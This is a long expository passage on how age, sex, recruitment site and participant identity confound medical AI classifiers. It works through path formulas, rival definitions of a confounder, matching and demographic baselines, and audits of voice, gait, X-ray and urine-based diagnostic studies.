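A short formula shows why the study data alone cannot separate a common cause from selection. Suppose a feature depends on diagnosis and confounder in a straight-line way:

X = θ_XY · Y + θ_XC · C + noise

Here Y and C are rescaled to have a variance of 1, θ_XY is the effect of the disease on the feature, and θ_XC is the effect of the confounder. Let R_YC be the correlation between diagnosis and confounder among the people in the study (it has nothing to do with the score R). If the noise is unrelated to the diagnosis, then

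**Cov(X, Y) = θ_XY + θ_XC · R_YC**

Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, derive this formula, in slightly different notation, from Wright's path analysis of the 1930s. Each open path contributes one term, the product of the strengths along it. With θ_XY = 0.2, θ_XC = 0.3 and R_YC = 0.6, the covariance is 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38, and nearly half of it comes from the confounder. The assumption about noise would fail if the features affected who is in the data, for example if people with an unsteady walk gave up on the walking test.

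The formula contains R_YC but not the reason for it, and Chaibub Neto makes the same point with diagrams. Features, diagnosis and confounder form a triangle whether the confounder is a common cause or is linked to the diagnosis through enrolment. In both cases, each pair remains associated even after conditioning on the third variable, so the two cases look the same in the study data. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as how common the disease is among men and women in the population.

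In the invented phone study, where a perfect sex detector has an AUC of 0.80, the odds ratio between sex and diagnosis is 16. Suppose the disease is rare and doctors use the detector on a population with equal numbers of men and women. If recruitment produced the whole association, the detector's AUC falls to 0.50. If the disease is 16 times as common in men, the AUC is 0.72. If it is twice as common in men, recruitment accounts for the remaining factor of 8, and the AUC is 0.58.

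Clinic patients are also a selected group, because they come with symptoms or on another doctor's referral. The imbalance among them may therefore differ from that in both the study and the general population. The next section discusses whether a classifier should use a real difference in risk at all.

### Patients and controls from different places

Sometimes a study recruits no controls from one of the places where it recruits patients. One of the four enrolment rates is then zero, and the odds ratio among the enrolled is infinite. The place can affect the features through the equipment, the room or people's accents.

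*Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* (Purkayastha, 2026) found that nationality was tied to diagnosis in the Bridge2AI Voice Dataset, a collection of recordings from the United States and Canada. Of the 106 participants with Parkinson's, 62 were Canadian, but all 147 controls were American. A perfect detector of nationality would therefore have an AUC of 0.79 for Parkinson's. For dementia its AUC would be 0.98, since 70 of the 73 patients were Canadian and none of the controls were. The classifier in the audit had a lower AUC for dementia, 0.895, but it may still have used some cues to nationality.

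Language can also be a confounder. According to *The Voice of Equity* (2026), every Mandarin recording in the speech data for the NIA PREPARE Challenge, a contest on detecting cognitive decline, came from someone with mild cognitive impairment. A classifier trained on these data could learn to give that diagnosis to every Mandarin speaker. Researchers cannot correct this by comparing Mandarin speakers with each other, because the data contain no healthy ones.

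Matching patients and controls on age and sex does not rule out confounding by other variables, such as the laboratory the cells came from. In *It's easy to fool yourself*, Venugopalan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2019) photographed cells from people with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, and from healthy people of similar age, race and sex. They tested a neural network on 12 pairs of cell lines, each from one patient and one healthy person whom the network had not seen. It did better than chance on every pair except the only one in which both cell lines came from the same laboratory. This is just one pair, and the researchers note that its cells may have been unusual, but the result is what one would expect if the network had partly learned to recognise the laboratory.

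Large differences between hospitals in how common a disease is can have a similar effect even when every hospital contributes both patients and controls. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% had a pneumonia label, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A neural network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from either place. A network trained to detect pneumonia on the combined data had an AUC of 0.931 on test images from both hospitals together, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within the NIH and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

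They then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and only the rates varied. With a 5% pneumonia rate at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test data and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 on the combined data and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data contained just 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are rough, but the gap is large.

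Part of the original difference between the hospitals came from the labels. The Mount Sinai software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used. Two people with identical lungs could get different labels depending on where they had their X-ray. Through this direct arrow C → Y, the hospital affects the recorded label, not anyone's risk of pneumonia.

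### Variables that come from the disease or its treatment

Hospital staff bring a portable X-ray machine to patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. If pneumonia made them so ill, the causal diagram is a chain, Y → M → X, where Y is the diagnosis, M is the type of machine and X is the image. The type of machine affects the image and is correlated with the diagnosis, so a classifier can use it to predict the diagnosis, as it can use sex.

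In the strict causal sense, though, the machine is not a confounder. The path through it follows the arrows from the diagnosis to the image, so it is a real but indirect effect of the disease rather than a backdoor path. A patient who had not caught pneumonia might have had their X-ray on the ordinary machine, but they would still have been the same sex.

An association that comes from medical care will appear in any hospital that treats people the same way, so testing the classifier at a second hospital may not reveal it. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube into the chest. A classifier could do well in many hospitals by detecting these tubes, but it could miss people arriving at an emergency department, who don't have a tube yet and still need a diagnosis.

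Other cues reflect a doctor's suspicion, so a classifier that uses them partly repeats what the doctor already thought. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) describes a skin cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another gave higher melanoma scores when there were surgical markings on the skin. A hip fracture classifier benefited from data on whether someone had marked the scan as urgent.

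It can be hard to tell which structure applies. Frail people may need a portable X-ray whatever is wrong with them, and frailty also raises the risk of pneumonia, so there is a backdoor path, M ← frailty → Y, as well as the chain. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a similar difficulty with classifiers that told COVID-19 from other pneumonia partly by recognising where the X-rays came from. Possible explanations include sicker patients being X-rayed lying down, which is a result of the disease, and a COVID-19 ward having its own machine, which is a result of how the hospital organises care.

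A cue that is easy to detect may do little to predict the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues trained a network that could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). But 93% of the portable X-rays came from the wards, so the ward share differed by only about 0.02 between X-rays with and without pneumonia, and knowing the department alone would give an AUC of just 0.51.

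### Recordings of the same person in training and test data

A person's identity can also act as a confounder, because it affects the features and determines the label. In the voice experiment with 22 mPower participants, each person had recordings in both the training and the test set, and the classifier used this overlap to recognize speakers. Recognizing speakers doesn't help diagnose a new patient in a clinic, who has no recordings in the training set.

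In 2017, Saeb and colleagues showed that dividing the data by recording can make classifiers look far more accurate than they are, and they recommended dividing by person. Little and colleagues agreed that this was a danger but warned against always dividing by person. If people differ greatly, those in the training set may not resemble those in the test set, and the classifier may fit badly. The lower accuracy from dividing by person could then be misleading.

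Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, proposed a test that separates the two explanations. It shuffles the diagnoses among the people, as the voice experiment did, and trains the classifier again. A badly fitting classifier should not predict shuffled diagnoses better than chance, so if the AUC stays well above 0.5 over many shuffles, the classifier must be recognising individuals. When developers divide the data by person, the shuffled AUCs centre on 0.5.

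A second test checks whether the median of the shuffled AUCs is higher than expected by chance. For comparison, it also shuffles the features among all the recordings, which breaks the link between people and their features, and recalculates the median many times. In simulations, Chaibub Neto and colleagues found identity confounding when a person's successive recordings resembled each other. They also found it when the recordings were independent but each person had a different average or spread, so leaving more time between recordings would not necessarily prevent it.

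## When using age or sex is an error and when it is not

Parkinson's disease is more common in men, so a classifier that gives men higher scores is using a real association. Researchers disagree about whether to call that confounding, partly over what the word means and partly over what the classifier is for.

### Rival definitions of a confounder

Chaibub Neto defines a confounder as a variable that causes spurious associations between the features and the label, and identifies confounders from a causal diagram. Linn, Gaonkar and colleagues (2015), in *Addressing Confounding in Predictive Models with an Application to Neuroimaging*, draw the same kind of diagram for brain scans, with age affecting both the disease and the scan. On this causal definition, whether a variable is a confounder depends only on the study data and the processes that produced them, not on where doctors will use the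 classifier.

Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, define a confounder as a variable that affects the features and whose association with the label differs between the sample and the target population. Ferrari and colleagues adopt this definition. Under it, sex is not a confounder if, for example, men make up the same share of patients in the study as in the target population, and likewise for controls.

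The two definitions give different answers when the disease really is more common in one sex:

| Men among the study's patients and controls | Target population | Is sex a confounder on the causal definition? | Is it one on the shift-based definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | Equally common in both sexes | Yes | Yes |
| 67% and 42% | Twice as common in men (67% and 42%) | Yes | No |
| 50% and 50% | Twice as common in men (67% and 42%) | No | Yes |

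Rao and colleagues give an example similar to the one in the table's second row. Researchers want to use brain scans to predict how depressed people are, and some of those people take a drug that affects the brain. If the drug relieves depression, the people taking it will be less depressed in the clinic as well as in the study, so the drug is not a confounder. Removing its effect from the scans could make the predictions worse. If the drug does not relieve depression, any link between the two in the sample probably comes from who happened to take part, and the drug is a confounder.

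The third row describes a matched study. Linn and colleagues write that age is not a confounder in an age-matched study and needs no adjustment. Rao and colleagues consider a balanced sample confounded if it comes from an unbalanced population. Matching patients with controls therefore removes a confounder under Linn and colleagues' definition but may create one under Rao and colleagues'.

Some definitions of a confounder are narrower, and two of them each exclude cases that the other allows. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) requires a confounder to influence both variables, which excludes age in a study where it is linked to the disease only through enrolment. Ferrari and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that the confounder has no causal effect on the label, which, taken literally, excludes sex in Parkinson's disease.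 Some brain-imaging researchers use the word even more loosely, for any variable that affects the scan but is not of interest. Rao and colleagues cite a study of Huntington's disease that removed "confounding effects" of age, sex and scanner without checking whether these variables were associated with the diagnosis.

The shift-based definition is better for judging whether a classifier's AUC will hold up in a clinic, and the causal definition is better for judging whether the AUC reflects the disease. Which question matters more depends on the purpose.

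### A disease twice as common in men

Take again a disease that affects a third of people and is twice as common in men. In a population of 900 with equal numbers of men and women, the figures are:

| | Ill | Well | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 250 | 44% |
| Women | 100 | 350 | 22% |

Men make up 66.7% of the ill and 41.7% of the well, so a perfect sex detector has an AUC of 0.625 even without any distortion from recruitment. Is the 0.125 above chance an error?

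Using sex is not an error in screening. If a health service can examine only 450 of the 900 people, picking them at random will find about 150 of the 300 patients, while examining the men will find 200. The service hardly needs a phone for this, since it can ask people their sex, and a rule based on sex alone would miss all 100 women with the disease. Still, a screening classifier that ignored sex would discard useful information.

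Using age or sex is an error when the classifier exaggerates its link to the diagnosis. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on the invented phone study, and the features reveal only sex. If the developer corrects for the overall disease rate but not for the sex imbalance, the classifier will estimate a man's risk at 67% instead of 44% and a woman's at 11% instead of 22%.

Rao and colleagues found that giving a model a person's sex can make its predictions worse. They trained models to predict scores on a short test of memory and thinking from brain scans, using samples in which men tended to score higher, then tested the models on people with no such difference. The mean squared error was 8.02 with scans alone and 8.43 with scans and sex. A second experiment, with the hospital where the scan took place as the confounder, gave a similar result. The researchers suggest that adding the confounder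 could still help when its link to the outcome in the target population runs in the same direction as in the training data but is weaker, as in the phone study example.

For someone looking for a biomarker, here meaning a measurable effect of the disease on the body, the whole 0.125 is an error. According to Linn and colleagues, the ideal dataset for this purpose would contain two images of each person at the same moment, one with the disease and one without. Sex would be the same in both images, so a sex detector would have an AUC of 0.5. Chaibub Neto has this purpose in mind when he calls confounders "clinically irrelevant". He notes that age matters in many clinical contexts but is irrelevant when measuring how much disease signal an algorithm has learned.

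When the aim is to study what a disease does to the brain, Linn and colleagues recommend weighting people so that age and sex are balanced between patients and controls. They warn that this weighting may not suit a diagnostic test, because the disease is probably not equally common at all ages in the population where doctors will use the test.

A third purpose is to add to what a doctor already knows. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* gives the example of Alzheimer's disease, where age matters for the diagnosis but an important question is whether a brain scan helps beyond the effect of age. By this standard the sex detector's 0.125 adds nothing, because the doctor already knows the patient's sex from the file.

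The phone's score can even do harm if the doctor counts sex twice. A doctor who knows the figures above starts with a risk of 44% for a man, which is odds of 0.8. The phone then gives a high score, which is 0.667/0.417 = 1.6 times as common among the ill as among the well. If the doctor treats this as new evidence, when it only reflects the patient's sex, the odds rise to 1.28 and the risk to 56%. For a woman, the same mistake lowers the risk from 22% to 14%.

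Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026), in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, measured what voice adds to age in detecting chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that becomes more common with age. They used recordings that 68 participants had made of themselves holding a vowel. According to the published description of the data, patients and controls were matched on age to within five years, but their average ages differed by 0.73 standard deviations. The researchers repeatedly drew age-matched groups, in which age alone had an AUC of 0.51. Their best voice model without age reached 0.717 (confidence interval 0.552 to 0.859), while models that included age reached between 0.531 and 0.679.

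They conclude that developers should leave such variables out during training, because a model given age learns less from the voice. That is reasonable if the age gap came from how participants were recruited. But when the test groups are matched on age, a model can't gain accuracy from the fact that older people are more likely to have COPD, so the result doesn't show that a screening programme should ignore age. With about two dozen pairs in each group, the difference between the models is uncertain.

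### Shortcut and overlap

The features discussed so far reveal only age or sex. But many diseases change the body in ways that resemble ageing. Glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, changes the appearance of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Ageing also changes the disc, and glaucoma is far more common in old age.

Sharma distinguishes two reasons why a glaucoma classifier might do worse once its features no longer contain information about age. The first is a shortcut, in which the classifier gives older-looking eyes higher scores because older people in the sample are more likely to have glaucoma. P(Y | age, sex) differs from P(Y) in the data, and the classifier uses this difference. The second is that the signs of glaucoma and age overlap, so removing information about age also removes some information about glaucoma.

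Among people of the same age, age no longer predicts the diagnosis, so a shortcut is useless, but an overlapping feature still helps. Sharma's test, which removes age and sex from the features before and after matching, relies on this difference.

Sharma treats the shortcut as a fairness problem, because the classifier would flag a healthy older patient, and the overlap as sound biology. But an overlap can also cause false alarms. Suppose glaucoma raises some measurement of the disc by one standard deviation, and 30 years of ageing raise it by half of one. A patient with glaucoma would have a higher measurement than a healthy person of the same age 76% of the time, but a 50-year-old with glaucoma would have a higher measurement than a healthy 80-year-old only 64% of the time. The measurement reflects the disease, but a doctor still has to use the person's age to judge whether it is normal.

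Sharma's definition also leaves out the target population. The link between age and glaucoma is real, so a classifier that uses age as a shortcut may work as well in a new clinic as it did in the study. There would then be no confounding under the shift-based definition, though the classifier's AUC would still overstate how much it had learned about eyes.

### Should a classifier ever depend on demographics?

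Some researchers worry about any classifier that can detect a patient's age, sex or race. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, examine whether developers should train classifiers so that they can't. The case for doing so runs roughly like this:

1. Neural networks can recognise demographic groups in medical images. Gichoya and colleagues found that they can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray when doctors cannot, and Glocker and colleagues found that networks trained only to detect disease also tend to represent the groups differently.
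2. A classifier that has this information can use it in its predictions.
3. Some links between group and disease hold only in the training data or reflect unequal care, and often nobody knows which ones.
4. Patients with the same physiology should get the same prediction, whatever group they belong to.
5. Developers should therefore make sure that nobody could tell a patient's group from the classifier's internal features.

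There is good evidence that some links are misleading. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) describes a score that estimates whether a woman who has had a caesarean can give birth vaginally. The score includes race and gives Black and Hispanic women a lower chance of success. Earlier studies had found this correlation between race and success, but its cause is not well understood, and Chen and colleagues warn that using it could worsen disparities in maternal deaths.

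They also retell a well-known case in which models predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital had treated these patients more aggressively, which improved their survival. The link would have held among the hospital's next patients as long as their treatment stayed the same, so checking for a shift in the population would not have revealed the problem. But a doctor who trusted the prediction and treated asthma patients less aggressively would have taken away the care that had helped them survive.

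Petersen and colleagues point out that if a classifier's internal features carry no information about a patient's group, its predictions can't either. The classifier must then call the same share of people ill in every group. A breast cancer classifier would flag the same share of men as of women, even though the disease is far more common in women.

They cite a result by Zhao and Gordon that puts a minimum on the damage. Suppose the classifier calls a share q of each sex ill, while the true shares are p₁ among men and p₂ among women. At least |p₁ − q| of the men and |p₂ − q| of the women must then get the wrong answer, so

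error rate in men + error rate in women ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

In the example of 900 people, p₁ is 44% and p₂ is 22%. Even if the features revealed the disease perfectly, the error rates for the two sexes would have to add up to at least 22 percentage points, for example 11% in each.

A milder rule avoids these forced errors by requiring the scores to have the same distribution in ill men as in ill women, and in healthy men as in healthy women. The objection is that the same score then corresponds to different risks for men and women. For example, a score that is twice as common among the ill as among the well, in both sexes, gives a man a risk of 62% and a woman a risk of 36%, because their risks before the score was known were 44% and 22%. This is how the score should work for a doctor who takes the patient's sex into account afterwards, but it is misleading for a patient who sees only the score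 on a phone.

Petersen and colleagues also argue that hiding group membership can violate the principle of equal treatment that motivated it. If ill men tend to have more severe disease than ill women, making the classifier's internal features look alike for both sexes means treating a severe case in a man like a milder case in a woman. Giving a classifier the patient's sex can also help it treat people equally. In Chaibub Neto's simulation with a strong disease effect and no sex imbalance, a classifier given each person's sex could subtract the difference between men's and women's features and raise its overall AUC from 0.84 to 0.92.

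It is also hard to say when a man and a woman have "the same physiology". Sex affects torso shape, organ size and how some diseases appear, and someone has to decide which of these to hold fixed. Petersen and colleagues conclude that a classifier's ability to detect a patient's group is not in itself unfair, though it allows the classifier to discriminate. They recommend checking performance in each group.

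Their replies are good arguments against a blanket ban, especially for age and sex, because doctors often know how risk differs with them. The replies are weaker for race in the caesarean score, because nobody could explain what the correlation stood for. In that case, the developer should have to justify using the variable.

### What matching can remove

Matching patients with controls of the same sex has a similar drawback. Salih (2024), in *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine*, warns that it "might block a clinical clue". Cardiovascular and neurodegenerative diseases affect men and women at different rates, and no explanation of a classifier trained on matched data can reveal this difference.

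In the population of 900, matching would pair the 200 ill men with 200 healthy men and the 100 ill women with 100 healthy women. Half of each sex would then be ill, so the matched data would not show that men's risk is double. A doctor can combine the classifier's score with the risk in each sex if someone has measured that risk. Otherwise, researchers need to measure it before they discard the unmatched people.

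## Comparing the classifier with age and sex alone, and testing on matched patients

Matching on sex hides the difference in risk between men and women, which is a drawback when estimating risk but useful when testing a classifier. If every patient has a control of the same sex, a classifier that has learned only to recognise sex gets an AUC of 0.5. Researchers can also leave the sample unmatched and measure how well age and sex alone predict the diagnosis. Both checks take little extra work, since most studies already record each person's age, sex and diagnosis.

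### A classifier that knows only age and sex

A demographic-only baseline is a classifier that uses only variables such as age and sex. Developers should train and test it on the same splits as the main classifier, so that both AUCs are measured on the same people. In the invented phone study, a baseline given each person's sex has an AUC of 0.80. An AUC of 0.80 for the walking classifier would therefore be no evidence that it has learned anything about Parkinson's, while an AUC of 0.95 would mean that sex can't explain all of its performance.

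When a paper reports no baseline, a reader can often estimate one from the average ages. If ages are roughly bell-shaped in both groups, then

AUC of age alone ≈ Φ((m₁ − m₀)/√(s₁² + s₀²))

where m₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation of age among patients, and m₀ and s₀ are the same for controls. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MALDI-TOF/MS Serum Spectral Profiling for Breast Cancer Discrimination*, did this for their own study. Their classifier analysed blood serum from 30 women with breast cancer and 30 without, and its AUC was 0.932. The patients averaged 52 years and the controls 45, a gap of about one standard deviation. Age alone would therefore give an AUC of about 0.77, and the team concluded that it could not call the result specific to cancer. A seven-year gap is small compared with many in this field.

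### Scoring people of the same sex or similar age

Sex cannot inflate an AUC calculated only among people of the same sex. This calculation leaves out every pair of a man and a woman, or 68% of the pairs in the phone study.

Age takes too many values to match exactly, so researchers either keep only people within an age band or pair each patient with a control of nearly the same age. Patients and controls within a band can still differ in age, especially if the band is wide. Pairing controls age more tightly but discards more people. In the phone study, pairing by sex would keep 20 pairs of men and 20 pairs of women, which would raise the standard deviation of a useless classifier's AUC from 0.04 to 0.065. According to *Unconditional or Conditional Logistic Regression Model for Age-Matched Case–Control Data?*, matching is efficient only if researchers don't have to drop too many controls.

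Researchers should check that the matching worked by computing the AUC of age alone on the matched people. In their study of voice and lung disease, Kafentzis and Arvaniti would not interpret any other matched result until age alone was at chance. They also found that the usual way to get a confidence interval, redrawing people from the sample many times, can undo the matching if researchers redraw patients and controls separately instead of in pairs. When they did this, age alone had an AUC above 0.60 in 14% of the new samples. Matching on age can also leave a sex difference, and Sharma found small effects in some image datasets that disappeared only after matching on both age and sex.

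A classifier that gives men higher scores has a lower overall AUC in a matched sample than within each sex, as in the earlier simulation without a sex imbalance. For the simulated classifier with a weak disease signal, the AUC would be about 0.60 overall and 0.64 within each sex. Researchers should therefore also report the AUC within each sex.

### Re-scoring and retraining

Re-scoring means computing the AUC of a classifier trained on everyone, using only the matched people. The result shows whether that classifier has learned anything that separates patients from controls of the same age and sex. The AUC can be low even when the features contain a strong disease signal, because a classifier trained on unbalanced data may rely on differences in age and sex instead.

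Retraining means fitting a new classifier to the matched people, so that age and sex don't help in training either. This tests whether the features can reveal the disease without help from age and sex. But the result applies to the new classifier, not the original, and the new one is trained on fewer people, so a low AUC may just mean that the sample was too small.

Doing both helps separate these explanations. When Coppock and colleagues did both for COVID-19, retraining raised the AUC only slightly, so the original classifier had probably left little useful information unused. The two results could also agree because their weaknesses happened to cancel out, which is harder to rule out in small studies.

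### The Bridge2AI voice audit

Purkayastha's team applied nearly all of these checks to the Bridge2AI Voice Dataset, the collection of American and Canadian recordings. Every Canadian in its Parkinson's and dementia analyses was a patient. The project grew out of a summer school on bias in medical AI, where participants with no experience of voice research noticed the age problem within hours.

The team further trained a neural network to detect Parkinson's. The network had 86.4 million parameters and had already been trained on two million general audio clips. Its inputs were spectrograms, which show how much energy a recording has at each pitch over time. The recordings came from 106 patients and 147 controls doing eight speech tasks, such as holding a vowel and reading a passage aloud. The team kept each person's recordings together in every split of the data. The baseline was a logistic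 regression on age and sex.

The patients averaged 72 years and the controls 45. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.843 for the audio model. This difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval for audio minus age, −0.088 to 0.032). Sex alone was barely predictive. Men made up 57% of the patients and 48% of the controls, which gives an AUC of 0.545 by the formula in an earlier section, and the measured value was 0.543.

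They then narrowed the comparison step by step:

| People scored | Patients | Controls | AUC of age alone | AUC of audio model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 106 | 147 | 0.875 | 0.843 |
| Ages 55 to 85 | 102 | 49 | 0.655 | 0.805 |
| Ages 60 to 80 | 84 | 45 | 0.568 | 0.787 |
| Ages 60 to 80, model retrained | 84 | 45 | 0.555 | 0.798 |
| US participants aged 60 to 80 | 39 | 45 | not reported | 0.726 |
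| Matched pairs from that US group | 28 | 28 | 0.504 | 0.760 |

Among patients aged 60 to 80, age barely predicts the diagnosis, but the audio model still does fairly well, so it has learned something besides age. Retraining gave nearly the same AUC as re-scoring. This is only mildly reassuring because 129 people is very little data for fitting 86.4 million parameters, and the retrained model's AUC ranged from 0.667 to 0.889 across the five test groups.

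For the last row, the team matched patients and controls on a propensity score (here, the estimated probability of being a patient given age and sex) and found matches for 28 of the 39 patients. The AUC of 0.760 has a confidence interval of 0.628 to 0.877, so it is compatible with either a rather poor test or a good one. It is also higher than the 0.726 for the larger group from which the pairs came, even though matching should, if anything, make the task harder. The scores are the same in both rows, so the 0.034 difference comes entirely from dropping 28 of the 84 people.

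Age matching did not account for country. All 45 controls between 60 and 80 were American, but only 39 of the 84 patients were. The AUC of 0.787 is therefore a weighted average of 0.726 for the American patients and a calculated value of about 0.84 for the 45 Canadian patients. The Canadians may have had more advanced disease, but a different microphone or room could also have raised their AUC. The team considers 0.726 the least confounded estimate. It may still be too high, because the data don't show which of the American clinics recorded each person.

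For dementia, age alone had an AUC of 0.905 and the audio model 0.895. Within ages 60 to 80, these fell to 0.598 and 0.809. The team does not attribute the 0.809 to dementia, because 48 of the 50 dementia patients in that age band were Canadian and the other two are too few for a comparison within one country. The pattern resembles the Parkinson's result, but it is not a second confirmation that age dominates, because both analyses used nearly the same controls.

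A review of 13 published studies on detecting Parkinson's from the voice found that only seven gave the ages of both patients and controls. None included a demographic-only baseline or tested its classifier within an age band. The review recommends all three as a minimum. Readers can't tell from the published studies how many of the 13 classifiers relied on age.

### Equal AUCs can come from different information

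It is tempting to read 0.875 against 0.843 as proof that the audio model had merely learned to estimate age. But two classifiers can have the same AUC and get different people right. One way to find out is to combine them. If the audio score were just a blurred version of age, adding it to age would not help. If the two were unrelated among patients and among controls, and both were bell-shaped with equal spread, the best combination would have

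Φ⁻¹(AUC) = √(z₁² + z₂²), where z₁ = Φ⁻¹(AUC₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(AUC₂)

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The baseline with age and sex had an AUC of 0.869. With the audio model's 0.843, the formula gives 0.93.

Purkayastha's team averaged the predictions of the audio model and the age-and-sex model and got 0.924. So the audio model supplied a good deal of information that age and sex did not, even in the full sample. This conflicts with a remark elsewhere in the paper that the audio model adds no measurable discrimination beyond demographics in that sample. The extra information was not necessarily about Parkinson's, since some of it may have reflected which participants were from Canada.

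*Radiomics side experiments and DAFIT approach in identifying pulmonary hypertension* (Priya, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021), a study of high blood pressure in the lungs, reports a more formal version of this check. The classifier used heart scans from 42 patients and 40 controls, and the patients were older and heavier. The researchers fitted a model that predicted the diagnosis from a confounder such as age, then added the classifier's predictions and measured how much the fit improved. They repeated this with 100 random shuffles of the predictions. The real predictions improved the fit more than any of the shuffled ones, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or 0.0099.

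The test is better than comparing two AUCs because it directly checks whether the scan adds information, but it can't show that this information comes from the disease. The patients were also more likely to smoke and to have diabetes, and the researchers tested neither as a confounder.

### The gait audit and the choice of baseline model

Wang, Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy*, examined a widely used public collection of walking data. Sensors under the feet recorded five minutes of walking by each of 63 people: 16 healthy controls, 15 people with Parkinson's, 19 with Huntington's disease and 13 with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The groups differed greatly in age and sex. The median age was 35 among controls and 68 among people with Parkinson's, and 14 of 16 controls were women, compared with 3 of 13 people with ALS.

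The task was to tell the four groups apart, scored by the average of four AUCs, each for separating one group from the other three. A model with 37 features of step timing reached 0.832. It beat all 1,000 models trained on shuffled diagnoses, so luck does not explain the result.

The baseline used age, sex, height, weight and body mass index, and its AUC depended on the type of model. The researchers first used a random forest, which had worked best for the gait features. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which splits people at thresholds such as "older than 52". With five variables and 63 people, the trees can make only a few coarse splits. The baseline's AUC was 0.751, and the gait model seemed to have a modest lead. With logistic regression, in which the predicted risk can rise smoothly with age, the baseline reached 0.812. The gait model's remaining lead of 0.020 is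 well within chance (confidence interval −0.086 to 0.120).

A weak age-and-sex baseline makes the main classifier look better than it is, so the researchers recommend trying several model types for the baseline too, since no single type is always right. For example, logistic regression would do badly if a disease were most common in middle age, unless the developer added a term that let the risk rise and then fall with age.

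The average over four groups conceals large differences:

| What the model used | Average of the four AUCs | Parkinson's | Huntington's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 gait features | 0.832 | 0.699 | 0.812 |
| Age, sex, height, weight, body mass index | 0.812 | 0.864 | 0.672 |
| Age and walking speed | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.642 |
| 28 gait features, without step durations | 0.755 | 0.629 | 0.768 |
| The same 28 features, age-matched groups | 0.585 | 0.469 | 0.789 |

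For Parkinson's, the five body measurements did much better than the gait features. Huntington's was the exception, with the gait features doing clearly better than the baseline. Adjusting them for age and walking speed lowered the AUC only from 0.812 to 0.804. The most important features measured how irregular a person's steps were, which fits what doctors see in the disease. However, the Huntington's result comes from 19 people, and no second group of patients was available to confirm it.

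The fall in AUC from 0.755 to 0.585 applies only to the model without step durations, which the researchers had built to leave out information about walking speed. The model with all 37 features still had an AUC of 0.791 on the same age-matched people. Only 28 people remained after matching, seven from each group, and the researchers repeated the analysis on them instead of re-scoring the earlier predictions, so part of the fall could come from the smaller training sample. When they drew 25 people at random without matching, the AUC of the 37-feature model dropped from 0.829 to an average of 0.731. The confidence interval for the 0.585 runs from 0.443 to 0.715, and Wang and colleagues treat the figure as a sign of the effect's direction, not its size.

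A repeat of the audit covered 110 other people, 63 with Parkinson's and 47 without, and the two groups' median ages were only four years apart. Age alone now had an AUC of 0.545, and the five body measurements did no better than chance. The gait model had an AUC of 0.828, which fell by just 0.015 after matching on age. Walking speed alone reached 0.746. The difference of 0.082 between the gait model and walking speed has a confidence interval of −0.023 to 0.189, so the study was too small to show whether the gait features add anything beyond speed.

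The researchers count walking speed as another demographic shortcut. But unlike age, speed is partly an effect of Parkinson's. A classifier that detects slow walking has therefore detected a sign of the disease, though one that doesn't distinguish it from arthritis. Comparing the classifier with speed alone is still useful, because a doctor can measure speed with a stopwatch and might not need the sensors.

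### When matching on age changes nothing

*Artificial Intelligence‐Based Urine Volatomic Assay for Multi‐Cancer Detection* (Campit, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) measured volatile compounds, which evaporate easily, in urine from 491 people with one of ten cancers and 200 people without cancer. The patients averaged 59 years old and the controls 41. The test's AUC was 0.990, well above the 0.814 of a baseline using only age and sex. The company developing the test funded the study.

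That baseline may be too weak. The formula based on average ages gives an AUC of about 0.87 for age alone, though it assumes that ages are bell-shaped, which may not be true in this study. Either way, the baseline is far below 0.990, and matching confirmed that age did not explain the high score. When the researchers re-scored 111 pairs whose ages differed by no more than three years, age alone had an AUC of 0.519 and the urine test had 0.994.

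The harder problem is where the samples came from. One supplier provided all 200 controls but only 59 of the patients. The other 432 patients came from two other suppliers. A classifier that perfectly identified the supplier, and used nothing else, would score those 432 patients above every control and the remaining 59 the same as the controls, for an AUC of 0.94. Suppliers could differ in how quickly they froze the urine or how often they thawed it, and the study had no data on either. One of the suppliers obtained samples from Ukraine and Turkey, where diets may also differ.

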